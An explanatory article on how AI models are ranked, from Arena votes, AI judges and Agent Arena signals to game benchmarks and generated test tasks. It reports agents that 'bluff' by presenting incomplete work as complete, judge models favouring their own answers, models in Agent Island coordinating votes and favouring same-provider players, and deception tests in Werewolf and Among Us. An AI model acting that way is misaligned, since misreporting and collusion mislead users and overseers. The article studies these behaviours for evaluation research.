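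Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. Its coefficient was 0.249, while theirs were between 0.019 and 0.031. An answer one unit longer therefore gets an advantage worth 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and 15th place in November 2026. With the correction, small models that wrote long answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

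The correction for length can be too large, because length is sometimes part of quality. If strong models write more because they explain more, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of those explanations to length and underrate the models. The regression also doesn't correct for features it leaves out, such as flattery or a confident tone.

Arena has used the same technique against biases in how people vote. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of ordinary conversations with a single model into contests between two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in these contests voters favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias when it began to count these votes in May. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes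 a rival ranking that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

### The factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026 Arena introduced a more direct check on correctness. According to Arena, a program samples contests at random and extracts every claim in the answers that someone could verify on the web. This includes statements such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not opinions about the president's performance. AI agents with search tools then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the contest on factuality, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win.

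The rating program fits one set of strengths to both kinds of result by minimising

L = (1 − w) · L_votes + w · L_facts

plus a small penalty that keeps the ratings stable. The two L terms measure how badly the strengths predict the votes and the factuality results. The weight w is 25% by default. If only one answer contains checkable claims and they are true on the whole, the contest counts as a tie. If they are false on the whole, the answer that made them loses. A model can therefore avoid a factuality loss by making no claims at all, and Arena relies on voters to penalise unhelpful answers.

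Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 contests. In the text ranking, 87% of claims were true. Factuality had only a weak positive correlation with human preference, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as w increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

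Arena's default weight for factuality can reorder models that are nearly tied, as Arena's leaders usually are, but it can't easily overcome a clear preference among voters. Arena expects the weight to make it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to reach first place, which is too strong a claim. Suppose the fit weights the average vote at 75% and the average factuality result at 25%. If model A wins 60% of the votes against model B, it stays ahead unless its average factuality result is below 20%. If A wins only 52% of the votes, it loses the lead once that result is below 44%.

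Averaging also gives a wrong dose in a medical answer the same weight as a wrong date, and adding true but trivial claims to the answer raises its score. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), visitors have to select the adjustment among the filters, so the ranking that most people see does not include it.

### Llama 4 and the model that nobody could download

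Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which placed it second. The score belonged to a different, experimental version that the public could not download. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, announced a change to its rules and added the released version to the site, where it entered the ranking in 32nd place.

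Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed the reason in a podcast interview that Willison quoted, saying that the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down". The two versions had much in common, so the difference in rank shows how much a developer could raise a model's Arena rank by training it for Arena's voters.

The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former engineer at OpenAI and Tesla, also became "a bit suspicious" of the ranking when a Gemini model that had disappointed him took first place by a wide margin.

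### The charge in The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explained that this mattered beyond the research world because investors with billions of dollars at stake in these companies were using the ranking to judge them. Cohere, which led the study, develops models that compete with those of the companies it criticised, but much of the study's evidence came from public data that others could check.

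The argument starts with private testing, in which Arena let developers enter unreleased models under false names and see the results before anyone else. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, while many smaller developers had none.

Developers could then withdraw variants that did badly and release the one that did best, without outsiders knowing how many had failed. The researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to see how much luck alone could affect scores. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with several other models in between.

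The researchers also criticized the uneven distribution of data. A company whose models appear in more contests collects more prompts and votes, which it can use for training. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) combined. Arena had also shown the large companies' models to visitors more often and retired fewer of them.

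To test whether such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on three training mixtures of the same size. They compared its answers with those of a standard opponent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from Arena. The model won 23.5% of these comparisons when trained without Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the mixture, and 49.9% when it made up 70%. Its score on MMLU barely changed, so the training apparently made the model better at producing answers that an Arena-style judge prefers without making it more knowledgeable.

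### Why the best of many scores is too high

Private testing of many variants allows the same selection by luck as entering identical copies, and the size of the effect depends on the number of votes. For a model that faces opponents of about its own strength, the standard error of its rating after n votes is roughly

347 / √n points

With 9,408 votes, the formula gives a 95% margin of ±7 points, the same as LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) showed for the leading model in October 2025. With 27,189 votes it gives ±4, but Arena's margin for a model with that many votes was ±5 in September 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. The formula therefore slightly understates the margin but is close enough for this purpose.

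Private tests can stop at 1,000 votes, when the standard error is 11 points. If a developer enters ten equally good variants, the highest score will on average be about 17 points (1.54 standard errors) above the true rating. With 27 variants, it will be about 22 points above. In November 2026, a model with a true rating of 1,510 would have ranked fifth, and 17 extra points would have put it level with the leader.

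The excess shrinks as new votes arrive, because the luck of the private test doesn't carry over to them. If 9,000 new votes join the original 1,000 in the fit, the 17-point excess falls to 1.7 points. A developer who picked a variant only because of a lucky score will lose most of the advantage within weeks, but the rating may still be inflated when the developer announces the launch.

The calculation assumes that all the variants are equally good. If they differ, the developer also learns from private testing which one voters really prefer, and new votes don't remove the gain from choosing it. Users benefit from that choice if they share the voters' tastes. But choosing this way can also lead a developer to a model like the experimental Llama 4, which did well with voters for reasons that had little to do with ability.

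### Arena's reply and its present rules

LMArena rejected most of the charge. It said that every developer could submit models for private testing, so it was not unfair for some to submit more than others. It published scores only for models that developers released, so they could not simply advertise their best private result. It also objected that some of the paper's simulations treated real differences between models as luck, and pointed out that a language model, not Arena's visitors, had judged the training experiment.

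The last objection is fair, so the gain from 23.5% to 49.9% is a poor guide to how much a model would gain in the live ranking. But the FLUX.2-dev result, which Arena published a year and a half later, shows that training on Arena votes can raise a model's rank with real voters. Llama 4 weakens the point about released models, because it had been an exception only weeks before.

Arena's rules are now stricter about which model a score belongs to. A developer who wants a score on launch day must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has tested that version. Developers must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena treats a score that includes votes from a private test as preliminary until enough new votes come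 in. Once Arena starts to test a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hold back the score.

Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, with no fixed limit. It sends each result only to the developer, who can withdraw a variant at any time, so the public still doesn't learn how many variants lost. Arena also still gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more variants gets more data.

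Arena's rules now treat public models more evenly, at least as written. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentioned extra contests for new and leading models and let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The current rules mention neither, although they still allow adjustments to how often a model appears.

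### Dishonest and careless votes

Anyone can vote on Arena, and several research teams have estimated how much bad votes could distort its ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about a thousand dishonest votes could noticeably change a model's place. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) put the figure in the hundreds. Both teams used simulations or past votes and did not manipulate the live ranking. The first team also worked with Arena's developers on defences that make such attacks more expensive.

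These numbers are plausible given how close the leaders are. In September 2026 the top two models were 2 points apart, and the leader had 27,189 votes. About 160 extra losses against opponents of similar strength would have erased its lead. A change in first place would have meant little, since the gap was well within the error margins, but companies advertise first place and seldom mention the margins.

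Careless voters can have a similar effect. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that if 10% of votes were poor, a model's rank could change by up to five places. Unlike random error, deliberate votes for one model don't average out as their number grows.

### AI models as judges

A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model in an afternoon can't wait for thousands of people to vote. A common substitute is to show another language model the prompt and both answers and ask it which is better. Arena uses a related method. Since July 2026, its AutoEval scores have given new models an immediate rating while human votes accumulate. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the scores come from reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people will prefer. Arena trained these models on millions of its own users' preferences, so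 they are likely to miss the same flaws in answers that those users miss.

The main argument for AI judges is that they often agree with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which made the method popular, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons when neither called a tie. The experts agreed with each other on 81%. This makes GPT-4 a good substitute for one more expert, but a judge can agree with people and still be wrong if the same features of an answer mislead both.

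The order of the answers can change an AI judge's verdict. In the same study, each judge compared pairs of similar answers twice, with the positions swapped the second time. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. These rates overstate the problem for ordinary comparisons because the answers were deliberately close in quality. The judges are also long out of date. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments needed.

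AI judges also tend to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) measured this on a popular automatic test by asking one version of GPT-4 to write either briefly or at length. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when asked to be brief and 64.3% when asked to write at length. The paper then used a regression to estimate the judge's decisions if both answers had been equally long, much as style control does for human votes. This narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the correlation between the test's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

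Using several judges reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it helps much less with mistakes the judges share, and models trained on similar data are likely to share many. If five judges are all biased toward longer answers, their agreement on the longer answer adds little evidence that it is better.

### When the judge is also a competitor

A judge may also favour its own answers. In a study published in September 2026, Arena reported that models acting as judges "prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do". This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, a judge with the average bias would choose its own 68% of the time. The increase can't be the same for every model, because a model whose answers people chose more than 59% of the time would have to choose its own more than 100% of the time.

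Comparing how often a model judge and human voters prefer the judge's own answers is better than just counting the judge's votes for itself, because a strong model should win often whoever the judge is. But human votes don't measure correctness. If a model solves a difficult problem that most voters can't follow, it may be right to prefer its own answer more often than they do.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. They call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer is better and harmful if it is worse. Models that were better at the tasks were also better judges, and much of the strong models' preference for themselves was legitimate. But when strong models got an answer wrong, they were more likely than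 weak ones to prefer it anyway. Letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

An AI judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, not because it favours its own work. A model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer, and counts only the difference as self-preference. With this comparison, across 37,448 queries, 51% of the effects that had first looked like self-preference remained statistically significant.

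Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an AI judge's scores for its own answers exceed carefully made reference judgments. The measurement is only as accurate as those reference judgments, and if other AI models supply them, it won't detect any preferences those models share with the judge.

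A judge's bias matters for a ranking mainly if it changes the order of the models. A judge that isn't being ranked doesn't rate its own answers, though it may still favour those of closely related models. For tasks with a checkable answer, Chen, Wei and colleagues' results suggest choosing a judge that can solve the tasks itself.

### Why Agent Arena gave up pairwise votes

Side-by-side voting works well for short answers but poorly for agents, which are models that work through a task with tools, for instance by searching the web, running commands and editing files. In November 2026, a typical coding task on Arena took Claude Fable 5.2 about an hour at its highest effort setting and cost $33. Few people would wait for two agents to do the same job and then inspect both sets of files.

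Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, therefore gives each session to one randomly chosen model and records how the work goes. Random assignment matters because users who pick their own model may bring harder tasks to the ones they trust most, which would make those models look worse. With random assignment, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks on average. Arena calls the method causal tracing and estimates each model's effect as

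effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome across all models

with every model counting equally in the second average. The program corrects for models that appeared more often than others and gives recent sessions more weight. If Arena also randomised other parts of an agent, such as its tools or its instructions, the same calculation could show how much each part contributed. At launch only the main model varied.

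Arena measured outcomes with five signals. Three were whether the user marked the task as a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages, and whether the agent fixed a mistake after a correction. The other two, which came from the agent's software, were how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. The program calculated an effect for each signal and averaged the five. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Arena's ranking at +12.19%, with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol at +10.86%.

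Two of the signals turned out to reward the wrong thing. The signal for corrections covered only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Since 30 September it has covered every turn that Arena can judge, and getting things right the first time counts. The signal for failed commands gave no credit to an agent whose commands never failed. Since 12 October it has measured failures per command, and a language model judges what counts as a failure. Many models changed places after that second revision, which shows that a ranking based on an average of signals can depend heavily on how those signals are defined.

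On 18 November Arena replaced the percentages with an index, which it said would give clearer scores. Separate rankings now cover coding, office work and chat, as well as individual abilities such as tool use. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which drew on 1.06 million sessions with 69 models as of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These scores come from single sessions rather than contests, so although they look like the ratings in the text ranking, applying the Elo formula to the 107-point lead would not give a valid chance of winning.

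On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,346 points, Fable 5.2 had 1,338 and Opus 5.5 had 1,334. Most of Fable's 107-point lead over Opus in the overall average must therefore come from the other signals on the page, which are praise, response to corrections and reliability with commands. A buyer who cares only about finished work would see three nearly equal models at very different prices, since the median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.60 with Opus.

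The new method also ranks models quite differently from the text votes. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in text, was seventh in coding, and Fable 5.2 was only eighth in text. Some of this must reflect real differences between chatting and programming. But three of the original five signals still depend on how users react, and users can react only to what they notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing, and a user who doesn't check the files may well click the approve button.

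## Ratings decided by games between models

A game needs no voter or judge if its rules decide the winner. Checkmate ends a chess game whatever anyone thinks of the moves, so a model can't win through long answers, tidy headings or flattery.

The results of some games still depend on opinion. In Werewolf, or in contests like the television show *Survivor*, players vote one another out, and a model wins by persuading other models. The players act as judges, like the AI judges in a side-by-side comparison, but they have a stake in the result.

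### The case for games

People who build tests from games hope to avoid both leakage and saturation. Murphy (2026) argues in *Agent Island* that a game modelled on *Survivor* has no fixed answer for a model to memorise, because the model's opponents adapt to what it does. Murphy also argues that the ratings have no maximum, because a good enough newcomer can always beat the present leader.

The premise about memorisation depends on how far the opponents adapt. A chess program replies to every move, but its way of choosing replies never changes, so a trick that beats it once may beat it every time. A language model can change its strategy during a negotiation after a rival breaks a promise, although its parameters stay the same from one game to the next. Against either kind of opponent, a developer can train a model on records of earlier games to teach it what tends to win.

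Models can play well-known games partly from memory. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* that the web contains millions of chess games. A model can recall the opening moves and has to work out its own only once the position becomes unfamiliar. Against a weak opponent, the remembered opening may already have decided the game by then.

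In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) measured how much training on game records can help a model win. They trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play in a card game, mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate against the same opponent rose from 16% to 30%, although it had not seen the test games.

Part of that gain may have come from better formatting. The model had to write its move between two markers, and if it didn't, the program played a random legal move instead. When the team read answers more leniently, another model, Qwen3-30B, went from about 5% to about 15% against a stronger opponent without any training. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that changing the details of a familiar game is enough to prevent leakage.

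### TCG-Bench and its hidden cards

Alrashed and colleagues built TCG-Bench, a card game similar to Magic: The Gathering, to make remembered strategy less useful. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero, using champions that stay on the table and attack, spells that work once, and tricks that respond to events. The program that runs the game is public, but the 30 cards in the official test are secret, so developers can learn the rules but not which cards are strong or how they combine.

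A setting called the rollout count, k, controls the difficulty. Before each turn, the opponent takes every legal move m, plays k random games to the end from there, and calculates

score(m) = (1/k) × the sum of the k results

The opponent then makes the move with the highest score. More random games improve the estimate and make the opponent stronger. The average win rate of the language models fell from 35.8% at k = 1 to 10.7% at k = 10 and 2.5% at k = 1,000. The paper covers 17 models. Its abstract reports more than 50,000 games in total, but its description of the experiment reports 42,750.

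Increasing k makes the opponent harder to beat only up to a point. With enough random games, each move's score settles at the average result of random play after that move, and further simulation changes nothing. A model that reliably beat this opponent would have saturated the test. Alrashed and colleagues accept that the opponent plays far from perfectly and expect to need a better one for stronger models. They also tried a more elaborate search method, but it was weaker at the settings they used, and models won roughly 56% to 73% of games against it.

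If the cards leak, the team plans to replace them and keep the program. This takes little work, but the paper's claim that it keeps scores comparable over time is doubtful. The team also published a separate set of cards, and at the same difficulty setting Qwen3-235B won about 19% of games with the public cards and about 33% with the secret ones. New cards can therefore move a score by about 14 points even when the model hasn't changed. To keep scores comparable, the team would have to rerun the old models with the new cards, just as the makers of a question list must when they replace its questions.

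The secrecy is also incomplete. Each model needs descriptions of the cards to play. Developers who submit a model for the leaderboard send a link to its files, so the team can run it privately. But the experiments also included commercial models from Google and xAI that run on their developers' computers, so the card descriptions were sent to those computers.

The paper's comparison of languages needs checking. The paper reports that Qwen3-32B did 47.4% worse in Arabic than in English, but its full results table gives the model 17.5% in both languages at the same setting.

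### Games that a model invented

Verma and colleagues had a language model invent whole games. For their test, gg-bench, OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then a program for each, at a total cost of $1,162. For every playable game, the team used reinforcement learning to train an opponent, which played against copies of itself and adjusted its play to win more often. During a test, the opponent also simulates 100 games before each move.

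Automatic filters removed most of the games, including those that crashed or never declared a winner. The last filter checked that it was possible to beat the opponent. The team saved four versions of each opponent during training and made them play each other. It kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the loser as the opponent for language models. In the 126 remaining games, the winning version won 91% of the time on average, so a much better strategy than the opponent's exists.

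Each language model played every game 30 times. The scores date from May 2025, and much newer models have since replaced all seven that took part:

| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| o1 | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 7.4% |

The top three models were trained to reason at length before answering, while the other four gave little more than a move. The gap between the two groups is too large to be luck. The order within each group is much less certain, since o1's margin of error was about 6 points.

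The opponents in gg-bench are frozen, so the premise that opponents adapt doesn't apply to it. Its protection comes from using new games, but these may be less new than they look. In one game, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Nobody may claim a square next to a claimed one, and a player who can't move loses. The first player can win by taking the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves, a trick that appears in many puzzle books. The filters also favoured games that are easy to program. Number games rose from 20% of the collection to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%.

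A win rate against a frozen opponent also has a ceiling of 100%. Verma and colleagues expect to raise it by having better models write harder games. As early evidence, they gave GPT-4o the same job as o1, and only 10 of its 1,000 games survived the filters. Eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe. This shows that a better model writes more usable games, but not yet that those games will be hard for the model that wrote them. In the present set, though, o1 did lose most of its games.

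### Agent Island

Agent Island comes closest to what the argument for games describes, because all the players are language models and they can respond to what the others say. Every game begins with seven different models, drawn at random and given meaningless labels such as PXBB to hide their identities. There are five elimination rounds, and each goes as follows:

1. Every remaining player chooses another for a private conversation.
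2. Every player makes a speech to the whole group about why it should stay.
3. Each player votes in secret to remove someone and writes down its reason. The player with the most votes leaves, and the program breaks ties at random.
4. All seven players, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

After the fifth round, the two remaining players make final speeches, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player therefore has to eliminate rivals without angering them so much that they vote for the other finalist.

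In one published game, with five players left, QSZX warned the group that PXBB and XTFR were criticising the same thing in nearly identical words and were probably working together. PXBB had said in its own speech that the two had agreed on a standard for voting. But PXBB, XTFR and a third player voted QSZX out, and all three gave the accusation as a reason. PXBB and XTFR went on to the final, which PXBB won.

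Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. The skill scores come from a Plackett–Luce model fitted only to the winner of each game, so a language model's chance of winning is proportional to its skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 was second with 3.10. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players were equal.

Based on their estimated skills, if GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 play in the same game and one of them wins, the winner should be GPT-5.5 about 64% of the time, though the two never played a two-player game against each other. This is equivalent to a lead of about 104 points on the Elo scale. The data leave little doubt that GPT-5.5 was the stronger of the two, but the range of estimates for its skill is wide, from 3.73 to 7.97.

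Some lower rankings mean very little because they are based on so few games. GPT-5.2-pro ranked seventh after five games, with a range from 0.37 to 4.67, and GPT-5.4-pro ranked 20th after losing the only game it played.

### Votes for the home team

Murphy also tested whether the eliminated players favour finalists from their own provider, the company that developed them. In finals between models from two different providers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider (95% range 4.7 to 11.8). This estimate adjusts for some providers' models being more popular with all voters.

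The preference was strongest for OpenAI, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic it was 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. The estimates for Google and xAI were 10.4 and 7.5 points, but they are based on too few votes to be reliable on their own. Since the labels hid which company had made each player, voters probably responded to a familiar style or way of arguing. AI judges that prefer their own answers may do so for similar reasons.

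This undermines the scoring, as Murphy acknowledges. Plackett–Luce gives each model one skill value, which must stay the same whoever else is playing. Suppose an OpenAI model reaches a final in which each of the five voters would otherwise be equally likely to choose either finalist. If one voter is also from OpenAI, a preference of 15.7 points raises the OpenAI finalist's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. With two such voters, it is about 62%. Adding OpenAI models to the pool would therefore raise the ratings of those already there, even if they played no better.

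The four highest-rated models all came from OpenAI, whose models filled about a fifth of the places in the games. Favoritism between models from the same provider may have raised the whole group above its rivals, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both would have benefited. The analysis covers only the final vote, so it is unclear whether players also protect models from their own provider in the elimination rounds.

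The models also received no reward for winning, and Murphy warns that they might behave differently if something depended on the result. Murphy published the games, including the private messages and the reasons for votes. This lets other researchers check the analysis, but it also gives developers a record of which speeches persuade these voters.

### Whether games have no ceiling

A newcomer can beat the leader only while there is room to play better. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so a rating based on that game stops separating players once they all play perfectly. Negotiation games have no known perfect strategy, so an absolute limit on skill is less likely.

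But models can end up with similar ratings without playing perfectly. Murphy concedes that if progress levels off, the leaders will trade wins. Something like this was already happening below first place. GPT-5.2 had a predicted 52% chance of beating third-placed GPT-5.3-codex, and after 999 games there was still about a one-in-three chance that GPT-5.3-codex was the better model. Estimating a 52% win rate to within two points takes about 2,400 contests between the same two models. When a game saturates as a test, the ratings are too close to tell apart, and more games help only if the models really differ in skill.

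The lack of a maximum also makes progress harder to measure. Because ratings are relative, a whole generation of models could improve by the same amount without changing the gaps between their ratings. A rating of 1,600 could therefore reflect very different abilities from one year to the next. To track progress, testers need to keep some old opponents in the pool.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with chess between language models. The models played through text alone, with no tools and nothing to check that their moves were legal. The ranking came from a competition in which every model played every other, separate from the three-day knockout that drew most of the attention. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised more than a hundred matches per pair. Chessdom,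 a chess news site, reported that the organisers later gave the number as "40+".

OpenAI's o3 came first, with an estimated human rating of 1,686, and Grok was second with 1,395. With that gap, o3 would be expected to score about 84% against Grok. The ratings are less reliable for comparing models with human players, since even ratings from chess.com and the international chess federation aren't comparable with each other. *LLM Chess*, another ranking, warns of this and sets its own scale by having models play the chess program Dragon at several levels of known strength.

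A model can also lose at chess by making illegal moves rather than bad ones. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* therefore estimates two abilities separately: how reliably a model gets through a game without timing out or repeatedly making invalid moves, and how well it does in the games it plays properly. A single rating combines the two, so it may rise when a developer only fixes a formatting fault. The method was designed using about 38,000 matches in 30 text games.

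*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. Poker tests how models handle hidden cards and luck. In Werewolf, a team of villagers has to use discussion alone to find the werewolves hidden among them. At the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, but Google has since released Gemini 4.

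Kelly presents Werewolf as a safe way to test both how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives. A ranking by wins may not measure deception. Mirakhor (2026) studied a similar game, Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew, using 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. Mirakhor recorded who won and also asked the players at fixed points what they believed. Ratings based on wins reflected how well crew members spotted impostors but did not reflect the impostors' skill at deception at all. An impostor can win by lying well or because the crew is careless, and the result alone doesn't show which. Game Arena's Werewolf ranking uses its own rating method, so this problem may be less severe there.

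### Tournaments between programs

Models can also compete through programs they write. *CodeClash* (2025) ran 1,680 tournaments in which these programs played games such as poker or a tank battle. The models rewrote their code between rounds, so they could respond to earlier results.

StarSkirmish gives each model one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 26 September 2026) describes the first version, which fitted Elo ratings to the results of a tournament between 50 bots written by language models and 12 written by people. A bot's rating therefore depended heavily on what the other models had written. If many of those bots had attacked early, a bot that defended well against early attacks would have rated highly, even if it lost to opponents that attacked later.

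The second version dropped Elo three weeks later. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) uses a fixed roster of ten competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. Each model writes five bots in separate runs. Every bot plays each member of the roster 18 times, and the model's score is its average win rate. New models can join without changing other models' scores, and results from different years should be comparable, but no model can score above 100.

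Models are still far from that ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first but won only 7% of its games against the three best bots written by people. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked second, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which were nearly tied with scores between 37 and 39.

Some of the ranking reflects how models used their hour. Those that practised more against strong bots generally scored higher, though Fable 5.1 was a clear exception. Luck also mattered, since Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst runs were 18 points apart. The practice opponents are the same 13 programs that determine the score, so a model can tune its bot to their weaknesses, and a high score may not carry over to other opponents.

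In the second version, scores correlated only weakly with a widely used general index of model ability (rank correlation 0.26), but they still tracked a test based on programming olympiads. McPheeters suggests that developers may have tuned their models for the best-known tests. That is possible, but the comparison covers only nine models. The second version also changed the software the models worked in and raised most of them to their maximum reasoning effort, which uses more of a fixed hour.

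## How a program generates test tasks

StarSkirmish scores depend on a fixed set of opponents, but a generated task needs none, because a program can check whether the answer is right. Programmers call the automatic production of such tasks procedural generation, which game designers have long used to build new levels from a few rules.

### The parts of a generator

A generator starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices. It combines those choices with a template or a set of rules to produce an instance, which is one concrete question. Difficulty settings control properties such as the size of a puzzle. The same seed and settings always give the same instance, so a tester can recreate a test from a few numbers. A program called a solver finds the right answer, and another called a verifier checks the model's reply.

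What makes an instance difficult depends on the task. *SPARK* (2026) uses 4,500 generated problems, and solver programs supply the answers. In its logic problems, difficulty depends on how many rules the model has to chain together and how many irrelevant facts the problem includes. In its graph problems, it depends on the size of the network, the number of connections and the complexity of the question. Every problem gets a difficulty score between 0 and 1, but each type has its own scale, so a logic problem at 0.5 may be much easier than a graph problem at 0.5.

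### One question from seed to grade

Subset sum is an easy task to generate. The model gets a list of whole numbers and a target, and has to find numbers on the list that add up to the target. Suppose the settings ask for six different numbers from 10 to 99, three of which form a hidden answer. One question then goes as follows:

1. The generator uses the seed to draw six numbers, for example 14, 23, 37, 41, 58 and 66.
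2. It picks three of them, say 14, 23 and 58, and makes their sum, 95, the target.
3. It fills in a template: "Which of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58 and 66 add up to 95? Use each number at most once."
4. The model replies "37 and 58".
5. The verifier checks that both numbers are on the list, that neither appears twice and that they add up to 95. The reply passes.

This question had to have a solution because the generator chose an answer before it set the target. The model found a different answer, since 14 and 23 add up to 37, which is also on the list. A verifier that only compared the reply with the hidden answer would have marked the reply wrong.

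### Several right answers, or none

Checking a subset only requires adding up its numbers, but finding the right one can take a long search. Six numbers have 63 non-empty subsets, and 40 numbers have about 1.1 trillion. A tester who chooses the answer first and builds the puzzle around it can therefore set puzzles that would be very hard to solve from scratch and still grade them instantly.

Other questions need a solver. If the task is to find the smallest subset that reaches the target, checking an answer requires showing that no smaller subset does. A tester who wants to include puzzles without a solution needs a solver to prove that every subset fails, because such puzzles can't be made by hiding an answer. The solver can also count solutions, which lets the tester discard every puzzle that has more than one.

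The largest published test of this kind is BeyondBench (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. For puzzles such as sudoku, its solvers either confirm that a puzzle has only one solution or list every solution. The verifier accepts any solution on the list, and the program skips puzzles that have none.

### How many questions a model has already seen

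A large supply of possible questions makes exact repeats unlikely. If a generator can produce M instances with equal probability, and K different ones are in a model's training data, then a test with n questions will on average contain

n × K / M

questions that the model has seen. With 10^15 possible instances, a billion of them in the training data and 1,000 questions, that comes to 1,000 × 10^9 / 10^15, or 0.001. A tester would have to run about a thousand such tests to expect a single repeat.

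Srivastava and colleagues make a similar calculation with a trillion training examples and put the chance that any one question is a repeat below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a test with 1,000 questions would contain one repeat on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. A single repeat can change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so this is still good protection.

M has to be the number of different questions the generator can actually produce, which is easy to overestimate. The subset-sum generator above can produce about 623 million lists with at most 20 targets each, so at most 12.5 billion questions. If a billion of them were in the training data, at least 80 of 1,000 test questions would be repeats. Drawing 20 numbers from 1 to 999 instead gives more than 10^41 possible lists.

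The seed can also limit how many different instances a program can generate. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and each gives one instance at a given setting. If a developer trained a model on the instances from a billion of those seeds, about 23% of any test made with random seeds would already be in the training data.

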